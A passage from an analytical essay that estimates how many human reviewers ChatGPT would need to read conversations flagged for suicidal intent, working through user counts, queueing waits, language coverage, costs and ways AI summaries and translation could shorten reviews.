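Social networks employ far more reviewers. In their first reports under the Digital Services Act, in 2023, YouTube counted 16,974 people moderating content for the EU, TikTok 6,125 and X 2,294. Meta has put its worldwide total at about 15,000. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 169 million EU users. If TikTok still had its 2023 workforce, it would have 36 moderators per million EU users. At the same ratio, ChatGPT would have about 33,000 moderators.

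That number is a poor target because crisis review is a different job. TikTok's moderators mostly decide whether a video breaks a rule and should come down, which can take seconds, and one bad video may reach millions of people. A ChatGPT conversation usually has one reader, and most of what moderators look for in videos doesn't matter there. A crisis reviewer has to read for longer, judge a person's situation and perhaps contact somebody. The comparison is more useful as evidence of what companies can afford. Large platforms have hired thousands of people to look at content, so asking for a few hundred crisis reviewers would not be extreme.

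### The basic calculation

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people out of 800 million. If software sent the most worrying 1% of them to human reviewers, and each case took 15 minutes, the 12,000 cases would take 3,000 hours a week. That would require 100 reviewers, each spending 30 hours a week on cases. The 1%, 15 minutes and 30 hours are all assumptions.

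ChatGPT has grown since then, though more slowly than OpenAI hoped. It missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and the latest published figure is more than 900 million. If the share in crisis hasn't changed, the calculation becomes:

| Weekly users | Share of the 0.15% sent to a person | Cases a week | Hours of reading | Reviewers |
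|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 1% | 12,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 900 million | 1% | 13,500 | 3,375 | 113 |
| 900 million | 18% | 245,000 | 61,000 | about 2,000 |
| 800 million | 100% | 1.2 million | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 900 million | 100% | 1.35 million | 337,500 | 11,250 |

The share sent to a person affects the number of reviewers more than anything else in the table. The 18% comes from the earlier invented example of a classifier followed by a stricter model, which left about 2,700 conversations to read for every 10 million users. That system was fairly accurate but would still need about 2,000 reviewers at ChatGPT's size. For 113 reviewers to be enough, software would have to screen out 99% of the people who write explicitly about planning suicide, and be right about nearly all of them.

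Fifteen minutes is also a short time to review a conversation. An average call to 988 lasts about that long, but a counsellor, unlike a reviewer, can ask questions. Sophie Rottenberg's conversation ran to nearly 1,800 pages. At a page a minute, a reviewer would need 30 hours to finish it, which is a whole week's reading time. In 15 minutes, reviewers will read the flagged messages, some of the surrounding conversation and perhaps a summary.

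The calculation covers only suicide, but cases involving psychosis, mania or plans to hurt others would need reviewers too. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It has published no estimate for people planning to hurt others.

### Why the queue grows before the team is full

With 113 reviewers, ChatGPT's team would have just enough hours to read the average week's cases. It would still have a serious backlog, because cases arrive unevenly. Five may come in one minute and none in the next ten, and reviewers can't use quiet periods to read cases that haven't arrived yet.

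Queueing theory gives a simple formula for one reviewer working alone:

average wait = t × u / (1 − u),

where t is the average time per case and u is the share of the reviewer's time spent on cases. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, vary in length and are handled in order. As u approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. A larger team sharing one queue does much better, because all its members are unlikely to be stuck on long cases at once. With 15-minute cases, the average waits before anyone starts reading are:

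| Share of time reviewers are busy | One reviewer | Twenty reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | almost none |
| 80% | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 98% | 12 hours 15 minutes | 34 minutes |

Waits rise most steeply as a reviewer's workload nears 100%. Raising a lone reviewer's workload from 90% to 95% would more than double the wait, though a manager may be tempted to fill the reviewer's idle time with more cases.

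OpenAI aims to complete reviews for trusted contacts in under an hour. A lone reviewer can average an hour from flag to decision only if they are busy less than 75% of the time, and even then more than a third of cases would take longer. To finish 95% of cases within an hour, the reviewer would have to spend three-quarters of the shift waiting for work. Fire stations accept this much idle time so they can respond quickly, but a company that judges its reviewers by how many cases they close probably won't.

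### Nights, languages and second opinions

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes 5.6 people who each spend 30 hours a week on cases. At 13,500 cases a week, about 80 arrive every hour, and 20 reviewers are reading at any given moment. If every reviewer can take every case, having 22 on duty instead of 20 would cut the average wait to about five minutes and raise the total staff only from 113 to about 123.

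No single reviewer can read every flagged conversation, because ChatGPT's users write in dozens of languages. In its 2024 report, OpenAI described a new moderation model that scored text in languages such as Polish and Vietnamese better than the previous model had scored English. Good detection in Polish is of limited use, though, if the flagged conversation then has to wait for a reviewer who reads Polish.

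Suppose that half the cases are in English, the rest are spread evenly over 20 other languages, and one case in five needs a second reader for another 15 minutes, for example before a report to the police. Each of the smaller languages then produces enough work to keep one reviewer busy 60% of the time. The second reader must also know the language, so each smaller language needs two reviewers on duty, while English needs 14.

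| What the team must provide | Chairs filled at all hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Enough hours for the average week | 20 | 113 |
| A short queue | 22 | about 123 |
| A second opinion in one case in five | 26 | about 146 |
| Two readers at all hours in each of 20 other languages | 54 | about 302 |

Reviewing conversations in multiple languages would more than double the number of reviewers needed. Reviewers for the smaller languages would be busy only 30% of the time, though they could spend the rest on less urgent work. OpenAI could save money by having no reviewers for these languages at night, but users who write in them would then wait until morning for a review.

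Paying 302 reviewers a salary of $200,000 each, the middle of OpenAI's advertised range, would cost about $60 million a year. By comparison, the latest federal contract to run the 988 crisis line averages $51 million a year. Outsourcing would be cheaper, but the work requires judgement, and a contractor paid by the case has an incentive to rush.

None of these figures allows for a surge like the one that hit hotlines after Robin Williams died. If the English-language cases doubled for a single day, 14 reviewers would have enough work for 24. By the end of the day, the backlog would be about 240 hours of reading, and a new case with no priority would wait 17 hours. Once cases returned to normal, the team would need another five days to catch up because it would have little spare time. OpenAI's on-call rota might help, as Crisis Text Line's volunteers did, if enough trained people are on it.

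### How much AI can relieve

Software can shorten each review. If OpenAI's safety summaries of earlier warning signs cut the average reading time from 15 minutes to five, and one team could handle every language, ten reviewers on duty at a time would be enough, which would take a staff of about 56.

Translation could make that single team possible. If every reviewer could read every case in a reliable translation, about 146 reviewers would be needed instead of 302, even if they read no faster. The risk of mistranslation is greatest where the meaning depends on slang or a joke. For example, a Tagalog speaker might recognise a farewell that reads as a polite goodnight in English. Reviewers should therefore be able to reach a native speaker when a case is unclear.

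Counting flags for each account would also help. OpenAI's 2024 report describes a similar automated system, which tracked each account's policy violations and sent the user warnings. Adam Raine's account allegedly drew more than 20 self-harm flags a week by April 2025, and such a system could also have moved it to the top of a reviewer's queue.

OpenAI's job listing *Technical Operations Analyst* advertises a London post in a group that builds automation, monitoring and decision tools for the company's safety operations.

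Ranking the queue, by contrast, doesn't let the team review more cases, and when the team is overloaded, a case the software wrongly ranks low may never reach a person. Filtering reduces the work, but reviewers can't correct mistakes in cases they don't see. If scores had decided what entered the queue, reviewers would never have seen Adam Raine's last photograph, which scored 0%. OpenAI can check for such errors by giving reviewers a random sample of the discarded cases. At ten cases an hour, the sample would take two or three more chairs, or about 14 reviewers.

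A summary can mislead reviewers in a similar way if they don't check it against the messages. If it leaves out that the user was writing a novel, the reviewer may send a frightening message to the user's mother. If it presents a real plan as fiction, nobody will call her.

A more capable model might eventually judge conversations better than a tired analyst with 15 minutes. Clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed in about a quarter of cases, so human judgement is a modest standard to beat. But neither a model nor a reviewer can find in the text what the user left out. To learn whether Daniel is alone tonight, for example, someone would have to ask him or his sister.

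Suppose reviewers confirm a third of the 13,500 weekly cases and spend 20 minutes on each, calling the user's contact and later checking that the contact reached the user. This would add 1,500 hours of work a week, or 50 reviewers. OpenAI could staff the calls with some of the reviewers freed by faster reading.
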